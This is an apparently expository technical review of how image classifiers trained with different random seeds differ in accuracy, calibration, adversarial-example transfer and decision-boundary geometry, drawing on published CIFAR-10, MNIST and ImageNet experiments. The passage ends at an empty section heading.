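| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 4.8 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.046 | 0.56 |
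| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.10 | 20.7 |

The ImageNet networks had the second-smallest spread in accuracy but disagreed with each other the most. On the 50,000-image validation set, the accuracies of two networks trained with different seeds typically differ by about 0.10 × √2 = 0.14 points, or 70 images, but the two networks predict different classes for more than 10,000 images.

### What a share of seeds says about one network

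We can reconcile the two figures using p(x), the share of seeds whose network gets input x wrong. If p(x) is 0 or 1, practically every network puts x on the same side of the boundary between right and wrong answers, while if p(x) is 0.5, the networks split evenly. The same reasoning applies to any other yes-or-no event.

An analyst can estimate p(x) by training K siblings and counting how many make the error. The siblings are independent draws, like K tosses of a biased coin. One toss has a variance of p(1−p), so the estimate has a standard error of

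√( p(1−p) / K )

For p = 0.3, the standard error is 0.14 with 10 siblings and 0.05 with 100. The formula is misleading when no sibling gets x wrong, because it then gives a standard error of zero. Ten siblings would all get x right about 5% of the time even if p(x) were 0.26, so ten correct answers can't rule out a fairly high error rate. With 100 siblings, the corresponding value of p(x) is 0.03.

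A larger ensemble gives a better estimate of p(x), but this only helps predict a particular network up to a point. Even if we know that p(x) is exactly 0.3, the best guess is that any one sibling classifies x correctly, and this guess is wrong 30% of the time. In general, a given network disagrees with the majority with probability min(p, 1−p). This probability doesn't depend on the ensemble size K, so adding more siblings doesn't improve the prediction once the majority is clear.

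Two siblings differ on the event if it happens for the first and not the second, or the other way round. The probability of this is

p(1−p) + (1−p)p = 2p(1−p)

which is 42% for p = 0.3 and reaches its maximum of 50% at p = 0.5. With more than two classes, siblings can also disagree because both are wrong in different ways, so their total disagreement can be higher.

### Why the average barely moves

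A network's test error is an average over N images. Let eᵢ be 1 if the network gets image i wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and write pᵢ for p(xᵢ). The variance of the average across seeds is

Var = [ Σᵢ pᵢ(1−pᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ) ] / N²

The first sum reflects how unpredictable each image is on its own. The second adds up the covariances, which are positive for two images if the networks that miss one also tend to miss the other. There are N terms in the first sum and N(N−1) in the second, so even weak covariances can dominate when N is large. If every image has the same p and every pair of images the same correlation r, the formula becomes

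Var = p(1−p) · ( r + (1−r)/N )

Adding images shrinks the second term in the brackets but does not change r. For example, with p = 0.05 and 10,000 images, the standard deviation of the error rate is 0.22 percentage points if r = 0 and 2.2 points if r = 0.01, even though a correlation of 0.01 is too weak to notice in any one pair of images.

Suppose that, in a test set of 10,000 images, every sibling classifies the same 9,500 correctly and classifies each of the other 500 correctly with probability p = 0.5, with independent errors. The number of errors has a variance of 500 × 0.25 = 125, so its standard deviation is about 11 images, or 0.11 percentage points of accuracy. The siblings therefore have almost identical accuracy, but any two of them differ on about half of the 500 images, or 250. Most of these differences cancel in the average because each network is right on about half of them.

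Suppose instead that each network gets either all 500 images right or all of them wrong. Every p(x) is unchanged, and two siblings still differ on 250 images on average (all 500 half the time and none the other half). But accuracy is now either 100% or 95%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. We can distinguish this case from the previous one using the covariances, but not using the per-input probabilities or the average disagreement. Measuring the covariances takes many networks.

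### Errors are nearly independent

Jordan trained 60,000 nine-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 at each of several training lengths. With 64 epochs, accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. To test whether some seeds produce better networks, Jordan split the test set into halves of 5,000 images and scored every network on both. The best network on one half was no better than average on the other, and the top quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. Le and Cao cite this experiment and give the correlation between the two halves as 3.1%. Picard's high-scoring seeds therefore probably scored well because of the particular images in the test set.

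Whether a network classifies one image correctly also seems to be nearly independent of whether it classifies another correctly. Of the 60,000 networks, 36.2% got test image 776 right and 60.7% got image 796 right. If the two were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of networks would get both right, and 21.84% did. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, a later version of the study, extends the check to all of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images. Only five pairs deviated from independence by more than two percentage points, and the images in each of those pairs looked similar.

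Tiny covariances over millions of pairs could still add up, so the more telling test is the variance of the average. Jordan estimated every image's error probability, assumed that all covariances were zero, and predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The observed value was 0.149. The excess provides an estimate of how much the networks differ in accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images:

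σ² = N/(N−1) · ( observed variance − Σᵢ pᵢ(1−pᵢ)/N² )

This gives a standard deviation of 0.033 points, so about 95% of the variance in test accuracy comes from the finite test set. The figures are also consistent with the weak correlation between the halves. Each half has twice the independent variance of the full set, so the correlation should be about 0.033² / (0.033² + 2 × 0.145²), or 2.5%.

This suggests that changing the seed shifts the decision boundary locally, and that the shift near one test image is almost unrelated to the shift near another. If the whole boundary moved in or out together, some networks would get most of the borderline images right and others would get most of them wrong. This is an inference from right and wrong answers, since Jordan didn't measure any distances.

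### Why some variation is unavoidable

The theoretical part of Jordan's study concerns calibration. An ensemble of networks trained with different seeds is calibrated if the share of networks that predict a class matches the share of those predictions that are correct. For example, of all the images that 30% to 40% of the networks call a dog, 30% to 40% are dogs. If every training run produced the same predictions, the networks would agree on every image, and calibration would require every image they call a dog to be a dog. A training recipe with no variation between runs can therefore be calibrated only if it makes no errors.

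With two classes, calibration even fixes the amount of variation. Let q be the share of networks that call an image positive. By calibration, the share of such images that really are positive is also q. A network is wrong if it calls a negative image positive, with probability q(1−q), or a positive image negative, with probability (1−q)q. The error rate on these images is therefore 2q(1−q). This is also the probability that two siblings disagree, which explains why disagreement roughly equals test error. And since the variance on a single image is q(1−q), half the error rate, independent errors lead to

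Var ≈ E / 2N

where E is the average error rate. In the example with 500 uncertain images, E is 2.5%, and the formula gives a standard deviation of √(0.025/20,000), or 0.11 points, as before.

Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way. It explained 99.6% of the differences in standard deviation between tasks. The textbook binomial formula, E(1−E)/N, gives about twice the variance because it describes one network tested on newly drawn images, and so includes variation in how difficult those images are. For ten classes, calibration provides only a lower bound on the variance, E/(10N). On CIFAR-10, this corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.075 points, half the observed value.

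Calibration is only approximate, though. If it were exact, the disagreement rate between sibling networks would equal their error rate. Summers and Dinneen's ResNet-14 networks came close, with 10.7% disagreement and 10.0% error. Their ImageNet networks disagreed on 20.7% of images but had an error rate of 28.1%, so they shared more mistakes than calibrated networks would.

The property weakens further when test images differ in kind from the training images. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports much larger calibration errors on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells. Ranking classifiers by agreement between networks still closely matched ranking them by accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979. Agreement can therefore help rank classifiers on unfamiliar images, but using it to estimate their error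 rates is risky.

### When whole networks differ

Errors are not always independent. After only 4 epochs of training, the test accuracy of Jordan's networks had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, compared with the 0.22 expected from independent errors. Some of these networks really were better than others, and those that did well on one half of the test set tended to do well on the other. Doubling the step size from its best value had a similar effect. It raised the observed standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but increased the underlying variance fivefold, according to *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*.

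The more important exception for robustness research is a change in the test images. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and estimated how much their accuracy would vary on unlimited images of five kinds:

| Test images | Standard deviation across seeds (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, a new sample meant to match the original | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.179 |
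| ImageNet-R, artistic and other renditions | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 0.257 |

The variance on sketches is nearly 60 times that on ordinary photographs, and a larger set of sketches wouldn't reduce it, because some networks are better at sketches than others. These networks are also a little better at ImageNet-R, which contains drawings too, but accuracy on sketches doesn't predict accuracy on ObjectNet. Seeds that are interchangeable on the usual test set can therefore differ systematically on a particular kind of altered image. The differences are still small in absolute terms. Jordan calculates that among 50 networks, one would expect to find a pair more than a percentage point apart on sketches.

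### What an ensemble can estimate

A seed ensemble is best at estimating the average over all seeds. The error of that estimate is the standard deviation between networks divided by √K. In the example with 500 uncertain images, 25 siblings would estimate the recipe's average accuracy on that test set to within about 0.02 points. The analyst must choose the seeds blindly and keep all the results. If the estimate is for new images, the choice of test images adds an error of about 0.11 points in this example, which extra siblings don't reduce.

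The ensemble's mean can also predict the average accuracy of one particular network, but less precisely. It will typically miss by the full standard deviation of 0.11 points, however many networks the ensemble contains. This works only if the average covers many inputs and the errors on them are nearly independent. Good results on the standard test set don't establish that for sketches, or for images that someone has altered to cause errors. Le and Cao found that certified robustness varies far more than accuracy. If a developer trained 100 networks and deployed the one with the best test score, that score would be about 0.28 points above average in the example, and nearly all of the advantage would disappear on new images.

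We can reliably predict one network's answer on one input only if p(x) is close to 0 or 1 and we have enough networks trained with other seeds to establish this. In the example, the ensemble predicts 9,500 answers perfectly and the other 500 no better than chance. The uncertain inputs are likely to matter most in robustness work, which deliberately pushes images towards the boundary.

Averaging over seeds can still show which images are generally difficult. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) measures how readily fine-tuned image classifiers forget individual training images. When every run used the same training images, the rank correlation between two seeds' forgetting measurements was between 0.37 and 0.59, depending on the dataset and network. If the Spearman–Brown formula for averaged measurements applies, a correlation of 0.45 between single runs would rise to about 0.89 between two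 averages of ten runs each. An earlier version of the study reported almost no correlation because it matched images by their position in the training list, which differed from run to run.

All of this assumes that the network comes from the same training recipe as the ensemble. The probability p(x) depends on the recipe, and can be quite different for two recipes with the same average accuracy. Jordan lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 recipe to about 87.5% either by removing augmentation or by removing 80% of the training data. The networks trained without augmentation had 3.5 times as much variance between runs as those trained on less data. Their majority vote was also more accurate, at 91.2% against 89.8%, so the errors must have been distributed differently over the images.

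Changing the training sample also changes the recipe. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) compares models that differ only in their seed with models fitted to resampled patient records. Individual decisions were more stable when only the seed varied, so disagreement within an ensemble trained on one fixed dataset would understate how much a model trained on other patients' records might differ. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), ensembles of networks with different seeds did not consistently reduce the disagreement between models trained on different samples. Bagging, which trains each member on its own random resample of the data, reduced it in every repetition of the experiment.

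Pre-training raises the same problem. Picard fine-tuned all copies of a given ImageNet network from the same pre-trained weights, so differences between the copies reflect variation in fine-tuning, not pre-training. An outside analyst who knows a network's architecture and fine-tuning data but starts from different pre-trained weights would be sampling from the wrong population. Training more networks from those weights would make the estimated probability more precise without correcting that error.

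## Adversarial examples tested on a hundred sibling networks

Testing one network's adversarial examples on a sibling shows whether the two boundaries run through the same places, which test accuracy and maps of the plane through three photographs can't show. In one published experiment, an adversarial example fooled 8% of siblings on average, and in another, about 90%. Most of the difference comes from how far past the boundary the examples lay.

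### Similar boundaries as an explanation of transfer

Researchers make an adversarial example for one network, the source, and try it on another, the target. The oldest explanation of transfer is that the two networks have similar boundaries. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, credit this idea to work by Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow in 2016. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the gap between boundaries. They moved each MNIST test image in a straight line towards an adversarial example and measured how far it moved before each of two networks changed its answer. For two fully connected networks, the source's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the two boundaries were 0.32 apart along the line. A change of length 1.96 would therefore typically cross both, and the adversarial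 changes in the experiment had length 5.

Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many mutually perpendicular changes to an image would fool a network, and found that convolutional networks shared fewer of these than fully connected networks did. For a pair of fully connected networks, about 44 changes fooled the source network, and 25 of those also fooled the target. For two convolutional networks of different designs, 15 fooled the source, and 2 of those also fooled the target.

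Two observations seemed to contradict the explanation. First, transfer is often asymmetric. Examples made for network A may fool B more often than B's examples fool A, but if similarity explained transfer, the two rates should be about equal. Second, targeted transfer, in which the target network must give the same wrong answer as the source, is much less common than untargeted transfer, in which any wrong answer counts. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reported that a different model rarely predicted the intended wrong class, even after larger changes to the image.

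Neither observation rules out similar boundaries. Suppose network A's boundary is 0.2 from an image and network B's is 0.4 away in the same direction. An example just past B's boundary fools both networks, while one just past A's boundary fools only A. Transfer can therefore be asymmetric even when the boundaries are parallel. The objection is even weaker for sibling networks. Because their seeds are interchangeable, the average transfer rate over many pairs must be the same in both directions, although the rates may differ within any one pair.

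Targeted transfer depends on whether two networks assign an adversarial image to the same wrong class. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) cites evidence that the boundaries around an image's original class align well between models, but the regions of the other classes differ.

Katzir and Elovici answer both objections by examining examples individually. An altered image x′ transfers exactly when it and the original x lie on opposite sides of a boundary in the target network. This is true by definition and doesn't show how similar the siblings' boundaries are, so they trained the siblings to find out.

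### One source and a hundred targets

For MNIST, Katzir and Elovici trained one convolutional network as the source and another 100 as targets, all with the same architecture, data and training method but different starting weights. They picked 1,000 test images and made 100 adversarial examples from each, using a method that follows the source's decision boundary and leaves each example very close to it. They tested all 100,000 examples on every target. For CIFAR-10, they did the same with VGG-19 networks and 100 images.

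For each example, they calculated the share of siblings it fooled. This share estimates the per-input probability p(x′), where the event is that x′ fools the network.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Average share of siblings fooled, untargeted | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Average share of siblings fooled, targeted | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Typical standard deviation among examples from one image | 0.02 | 0.19 |
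| Standard deviation among all examples | 0.18 | 0.45 |

Most of these examples failed to fool most siblings, so the siblings' boundaries were not in exactly the same places. But when a sibling was fooled, it often predicted the same wrong class as the source network. The wrong class matched in 64% of successful transfers on CIFAR-10 (0.23/0.36) and in a quarter of them on MNIST. A random choice among the nine wrong classes would match 11% of the time.

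Transfer also depended heavily on the image. On MNIST, adversarial examples made from the same image fooled nearly the same share of siblings, but that share varied widely between images. It was low or negligible for most images and high for a few. The pattern was weaker on CIFAR-10, where two changes to the same photograph could fool quite different numbers of siblings. Paiton and colleagues found a similar pattern on MNIST when they measured the distance from images to the decision boundary. The distance varied less across five seeds for one image than across images for one seed.

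Katzir and Elovici conclude that it is practically impossible to predict whether a given example will fool a given network without access to its weights. Their CIFAR-10 figures seem to point the other way. Shares that average 0.36 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.48, and they reach it only if every example fools either all of the siblings or none. The reported value of 0.45 is close to that limit. The average of p² is the squared mean plus the variance, so

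average of p(1−p) = 0.36 − 0.36² − 0.45² ≈ 0.028

Two siblings would react differently to the same example in twice this share of cases, or about 6%. If that is right, someone who could train a seed ensemble and test an example on it would usually predict correctly whether the example would fool another sibling. (The 0.45 can't refer to targeted transfer, because shares that average 0.23 can't have a standard deviation above 0.42.) The calculation is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that perfect transfer was extremely rare, since it implies that some examples fooled more than 90% of the siblings. The share of siblings fooled by each example would show whether the calculation is right. On MNIST, prediction is easy because examples fail to transfer 92% of the time.

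A high transfer rate does not prove that two classifiers have similar boundaries. They also tried the MNIST examples on 100 random forests, classifiers that combine many decision trees and divide the space of images into boxes. The examples fooled 74% of the forests on average, compared with 8% of the siblings. This is probably because the forests were more fragile, not because their boundaries were closer to the source's than the siblings' were. Testing random changes of the same size would have helped to check this. The correlation between an example's success on the forests and on the siblings was only 0.24.

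### Changing the source network

All of those examples came from one source per dataset. To see how much the source's seed mattered, Katzir and Elovici trained two VGG-19 sources and 100 targets on CIFAR-10. They made 10,000 examples from each source with matching settings, so each example had a counterpart from the other source. The outcomes for the two counterparts matched in 80% of cases for untargeted transfer and 82% for targeted transfer.

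Most of the matches were shared failures. Without the examples that fooled no sibling from either source, agreement fell to 27% and 14%. The two untargeted figures imply that the removed examples made up about 73% of the total.

Neither percentage means much without the underlying success rate. Suppose each source's examples succeeded independently in 10% of cases. Their outcomes would still match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. After removing the cases where both failed, agreement would drop to 0.01/0.19, or 5%. High agreement can therefore arise without a shared boundary, and removing joint failures lowers agreement even when the sources have something in common.

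The comparison also mixes two effects. Each source has its own boundary, so the two partners are different altered images. Their outcomes may differ because the sources' boundaries lie in different places, or because the target's boundary happens to pass between two nearby points. Separating these effects would require knowing how far apart the partners were. The single-source experiments are easier to interpret because every sibling was tested on the same altered image.

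### Ninety per cent transfer between ten seeds

Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) seemingly reached the opposite conclusion in *TREND*. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, then generated adversarial images on each network and tested them on the other nine, giving 90 pairings of source and target. For each pairing, they used test images that both networks classified correctly and allowed every pixel value to change by up to 8 of its 255 levels. On average, 9,085 altered images fooled the source and 8,166 of these also fooled the target, a transfer rate of 89.9%. The number transferred had a standard deviation of only 104 across pairings, and the researchers concluded that initialisation does not play a significant role in transfer.

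As with test accuracy, a stable average doesn't show that the same images transfer each time. If each image's outcome were independent, the standard deviation would be at most √(9,085 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 29. The actual spread is larger, probably because some networks were better sources or easier targets than others. In Jordan's experiments, by contrast, errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images were nearly independent.

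The same ten networks also produced very low transfer rates. Ravikumar and colleagues repeated the test with methods that search for the smallest successful change, and with a variant that continues until the source network misclassifies the image with high confidence. Lengths in the table are Euclidean, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| How the examples were made | Average length of change | Transfer rate (%) |
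|---|---|---|
| Smallest change (Carlini–Wagner method) | 0.18 | 3.9 |
| Smallest change (DeepFool method) | 0.41 | 5.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner, continued until the source is confident | 0.99 | 82.9 |
| Largest allowed change of 8 levels per pixel | 1.41 | 89.9 |

Every row uses the same seeds, architecture and data. The sibling networks can look almost identical or almost unrelated depending on how the researcher makes the adversarial examples, so a transfer rate reported without the perturbation size is weak evidence about their decision boundaries.

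Perturbation size also explains an asymmetry between optimizers. With the confident variant, 88.3% of examples made for ResNet-18 networks trained with SGD fooled networks trained with Adam, but only 14.9% transferred the other way. The perturbations made for the Adam networks were much smaller, with an average length of 0.27 compared with 0.99 for the SGD networks. When examples from both sources used the limit of 8 levels per pixel, the rates were 91.6% and 95.3%.

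The 90% figure doesn't apply to every recipe either. At the same pixel limit, transfer between seeds was 98.2% for ResNet-18 with Adam but 58.6% for VGG-11 with SGD. The researchers also plotted transfer against the size of the change for several pairs of networks, and the curves crossed, so the pair with more transfer at one size can have less at another.

### Exact position and rough position

Suppose we change an image in some direction u, chosen because it fools the source. Let d_S(u) be the distance to the source's boundary in that direction and d_T(u) the distance to the target's. If the path crosses each boundary once, a change of length ℓ fools both networks when

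ℓ > d_S(u) and ℓ > d_T(u)

An adversarial example just past the source's boundary has a perturbation barely longer than d_S(u), the distance to that boundary in direction u. It transfers only if the target's boundary is at least as close in that direction, so it tests the boundary's exact position. A perturbation several times longer can transfer even if the target's boundary is much farther away, so it tests only whether the target has a boundary somewhere along the path.

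If the two distances were interchangeable, half of the examples just past the source's boundary would transfer. The actual rates are far lower, at 4% to 6%, probably because the method searches for the direction in which the source is weakest, without regard to the sibling. Even with a low transfer rate, the siblings' boundaries could therefore be equally close to the image but closest in different directions.

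Suppose the source and target networks both have flat boundaries 0.2 from an image, and the shortest routes to them differ by an angle φ. The distance to the target's boundary along the source's shortest route is then 0.2/cos φ, which is 0.4 at 60 degrees and 1.15 at 80 degrees. A change of length 1.41 along that route would cross the target's boundary at any angle up to about 82 degrees, so adversarial examples can transfer almost perfectly between networks whose boundaries face very different directions.

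Even so, large changes transfer far more often than they would by chance, since a random change of length 1.41 moves an image only about 0.025 towards a flat boundary. The directions that led to errors must have had much in common across the siblings in the *TREND* experiment.

Some of what the networks share may come from the data. Tramèr and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the digit 3 from the digit 7, then shifted each image towards the other class, along the line between the average 3 and the average 7. They computed this direction from the images alone. A shift of length 4 left the digits recognisable but reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 99.9% to 76%, and a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%. An accurate classifier has to put a boundary somewhere between the classes, so a large enough shift in this direction can fool networks whose boundaries differ in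 detail.

Katzir and Elovici's 36% for VGG-19 is higher than the 4% to 6% for the smallest changes to ResNet-18 inputs, although both sets of examples lie at the source network's boundary. Architecture may explain part of the difference. Katzir and Elovici also made 100 examples from each image, which likely contributed because these can't all have been at the nearest point of the boundary. Many probably required larger changes to the image, in directions less specific to the source.

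### Two copies of an ImageNet network

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, ran an earlier test on larger images. They trained two copies of Inception v3, an ImageNet network, with different starting weights and data order. They also trained a version with a different activation function (the function applied between layers) and the newer Inception v4. They altered 1,000 images, changing each pixel by up to 16 of 255 levels, kept those that fooled the source network, and counted how many of these the target network misclassified. All figures below are percentages, and the ranges cover both copies as sources.

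| How the examples were made | To the other copy | To the version with another activation function | To Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 56–58 | 58–59 | 47–51 |
| Many small steps | 41–46 | 40–45 | 30–33 |
| Many small steps towards the least likely class | 13–15 | 13 | 9–10 |

The methods all had the same pixel limit, so the size of the changes can't fully explain the differences in transfer. The methods with many steps fooled the source more reliably but transferred less well. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that these methods overfit to the source's particular weights, much as a network can overfit to its training images. Within each method, larger changes transferred better. When the limit rose from 8 levels to 16, the number of examples that fooled the source grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the other copy grew by more than 20%.

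The lowest rates may overstate transfer. The researchers required the source, but not the target, to classify the unaltered image correctly. At the error and disagreement rates that Summers and Dinneen measured for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a network could misclassify up to 14% of the images that its sibling got right. Inception v3 is more accurate, so its figure should be lower, but some of the 13–15% is probably ordinary error rather than transfer. Ravikumar and colleagues avoided this problem by using only images that both networks classified correctly, and Katzir and Elovici avoided it by counting changes in the target's own answer.

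More surprisingly, siblings were not much easier to fool than other networks. The version with another activation function was about as easy to fool as an exact copy, and Inception v4 was only somewhat harder. The gap would probably be larger if siblings shared fine boundary details that other networks lacked. At 16 levels per pixel, however, the test may be too coarse to detect such details.

### Attack directions that align early

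Sibling networks' adversarial directions can become related before the networks have learned anything useful. In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) trained pairs of networks from independent random weights and measured the angle between their adversarial directions after every training step, averaged over 100 test images. For two fully connected networks learning to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, the angle started near 90 degrees. It fell below 40 degrees after a single step, although the networks had seen different batches of 128 images and their accuracy was still 50%, no better than chance. The effect also appeared in convolutional networks, including a VGG-11 that learned to tell goldfish from white sharks.

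BenShmuel traced the alignment to the first layer's weights. Each first-layer neuron has one weight per input value, so an update to its weights is a direction in image space. The updates in two separate networks differed by about 74 to 76 degrees, compared with about 89 for unrelated directions. If the first step is large, the updates outweigh the random starting weights, and the adversarial directions follow the updates. The effect is stronger with Adam, whose first step shifts nearly every weight by the full step size, however small its gradient.

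The link between these angles and transfer is weaker because BenShmuel replaced every angle a above 90 degrees with 180 − a, so two exactly opposite directions count as perfectly aligned. In that case, a change that pushes one network towards an error would push the other away from it. A small angle shows that both networks are sensitive along the same line, but the direction along it that leads to an error may differ between them.

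The effect of the step size can last. BenShmuel trained pairs of convolutional networks to distinguish airplanes from automobiles with step sizes of 0.01 and 0.0001. Both settings reached about the same accuracy, but the final angles between adversarial directions were very different, which BenShmuel attributes to stronger early alignment with larger steps. The experiments used two classes at a time, so the angles may differ with ten. The results still suggest that the training recipe affects how much siblings share, even when accuracy is about the same.

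### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison between seeds. It studied 50 networks modelled on the fruit fly's visual system, which all have connections fixed by a wiring map of the fly's brain but differ in their trained parameters. For comparison, Dhawan trained convolutional networks of three sizes on the same task, estimating motion in short films. An adversarial change counted as successful if it reversed a network's estimate of the direction in which a striped pattern was moving.

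| Networks | Transfer at the source's smallest successful size | Transfer at a fixed size | Average cosine between input gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly networks | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Convolutional networks of one size, different seeds | 0.29 | 0.50 | −0.08 |

The input gradient is the direction in which a small change to the film affects the network's output fastest. A cosine of 1 means that two networks' gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Transfer increased with the size of the change in both families, as it did for ResNet-18. The ranking of the families also reversed as the changes grew, so testing only one size could have made either family look more consistent. The average cosine between the convolutional networks' gradients was slightly below 0, yet half of the larger changes transferred. This is good evidence that networks can share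 rough weaknesses without being most sensitive in the same direction. Dhawan tested only six convolutional networks for transfer, with two seeds of each network size, so the figures for that family are based on six source–target pairings.

Some theoretical work looks to the data to explain why networks share weaknesses. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) starts from the observation that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. Correlations in the data constrain this overlap, and networks that arrange their features similarly should be vulnerable to the same attacks. For linear models, *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that the transfer of attacks between two models is directly related to their similarity. The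 relation is much simpler for a linear model than for a convolutional network because a linear model has a single flat boundary.

To prove that someone has copied their network, engineers check whether the suspect network gives the same labels as theirs to specially made images, called fingerprints. The test relies on sibling networks labelling these images differently. *IPGuard* (2019) places the images near the original network's decision boundary. It tested the method on 50 sibling ResNet-20 networks for CIFAR-10, with accuracies between 91% and 92%, and on 50 siblings of a wider network for CIFAR-100. The siblings rarely gave the fingerprint images the same labels as the original.

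One setting controls how far past the boundary the method places the images. Moving them farther lets the fingerprint survive small modifications to a stolen copy, but also makes independently trained networks more likely to match it. Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off in *IrisFP* and try to avoid it by placing images near the point where all the classes meet. Their independently trained networks also vary in architecture and training data, so their results don't isolate the effect of the seed.

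## A study of boundary geometry that measures one seed per network

Transfer tests check whether the same change moves an image across two networks' boundaries, but they don't measure each boundary's distance from the image or its curvature. Paiton and colleagues measured both, using one seed for each CIFAR-10 network. They justified this with a five-seed check on MNIST. Their main findings probably don't depend on the seed, but the check is too narrow to show that networks differing only in seed have the same boundary around a given image.

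### Fifty directions around an image

The method starts with a test image x that the network classifies correctly. A numerical solver looks for the shortest change δ that makes the network misclassify the image, by minimising

1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖

Here L is the network's loss on the altered image. It is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. The second term penalises large changes to the image, and a binary search sets its weight κ. All pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

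The solver then searches for a short change perpendicular to the first, then one perpendicular to both, and so on until it has found 50. Each search has fewer directions to choose from, so the distances generally grow. They are upper bounds because a search may miss a shorter change.

If the boundary were a single flat surface, the shortest change that reaches it would meet it at a right angle, and directions perpendicular to that change would never cross it. Short distances to the boundary in many of these perpendicular directions therefore mean that the boundary bends around the image or that separate pieces of it lie on different sides.

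Many earlier studies chose perpendicular directions and then clipped the pixel values to the valid range, which changes the directions. Paiton and colleagues tested the effect of clipping on 100 MNIST images, using the method Tramèr and colleagues used to count perpendicular changes that fool two networks. After clipping, no pair of directions was exactly perpendicular, so those counts are less reliable than they seem.

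The 50 changes span a subspace containing every sum of their multiples. To see whether the boundary stays close in directions that combine the changes, the researchers drew 100 random directions in this subspace and located the boundary along each by binary search. They kept only boundary points that were valid images, which left at least 40% of the directions for ordinary networks and 60% for adversarially trained ones. Distant boundary points are more likely to fall outside the pixel range and be discarded, so the averages probably understate the distances somewhat.

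Curvature describes how sharply the boundary bends. In each direction it is 1/r, where r is the radius of the circle that fits the bend, so a flat boundary has a curvature of 0. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, each boundary point has 3,071 principal curvatures, which are positive where the boundary bends inward around the image and negative where it bends away. The calculation needs second derivatives, which are zero for ReLU wherever they exist, so the researchers used networks with the smoother function ELU. They tested their formula on spheres, whose curvatures are known. On a sphere of radius 1 in five dimensions, where every curvature is 1, their formula was correct to within rounding error, while two earlier formulas were off by 0.2 and 72 on average.

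### Longer distances and flatter boundaries

The study compared ResNet-50 with WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers and 16 times the usual width. Each had an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, for a total of four networks with one seed each. The researchers used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class.

The table shows how many of the 100 images ResNet-50 misclassified after a change of a given length. (The published figures are accuracies, which appear to be the share of images still classified correctly multiplied by the network's overall accuracy. Every one of them converts to a whole number of images.)

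| Length of change | Ordinary, nearest direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, nearest direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

Interpolating between the rows gives a median distance to the boundary of about 0.11 for the ordinary network and 0.84 for the adversarially trained one. The distance grew mostly in the first few dimensions. Changes to the image became visible at about the twentieth direction for the adversarially trained network, and only beyond the fiftieth for the ordinary one.

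The upper bounds seem fairly tight. In late 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed the adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 69.24% accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks with changes of length 0.5. The corresponding figure from Paiton and colleagues is 65.4%, and the difference of about 4 points is within sampling error for 100 images.

Adversarial training also flattened the boundary, more so near the images than farther away. In ordinary networks, the boundary close to an image tended to have negative curvature. Both kinds of network had more extreme curvature in the subspaces that the solver found than in random ones. To isolate the effect of training, *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) compared a ResNet-18 before and after fine-tuning on adversarial examples, so both versions came from the same starting weights.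 Paiton and colleagues compared separately trained networks, so the seed could have caused any small difference between them.

Architecture mattered much less than adversarial training. The two ordinary networks had nearly the same boundary distances, while the adversarially trained WideResNet had larger distances than the adversarially trained ResNet-50. RobustBench shows the same ordering for changes of length 0.5, with 74.50% accuracy for the WideResNet (80.53% with extra training data), 69.24% for the ResNet-50 and zero for an ordinary network. Since the two adversarially trained networks also differ in their training settings and seeds, the gap between them can't be attributed to architecture alone. The researchers think the training settings had more effect. The curvature comparison uses only ten images and eight directions for the WideResNet.

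### The five-seed check

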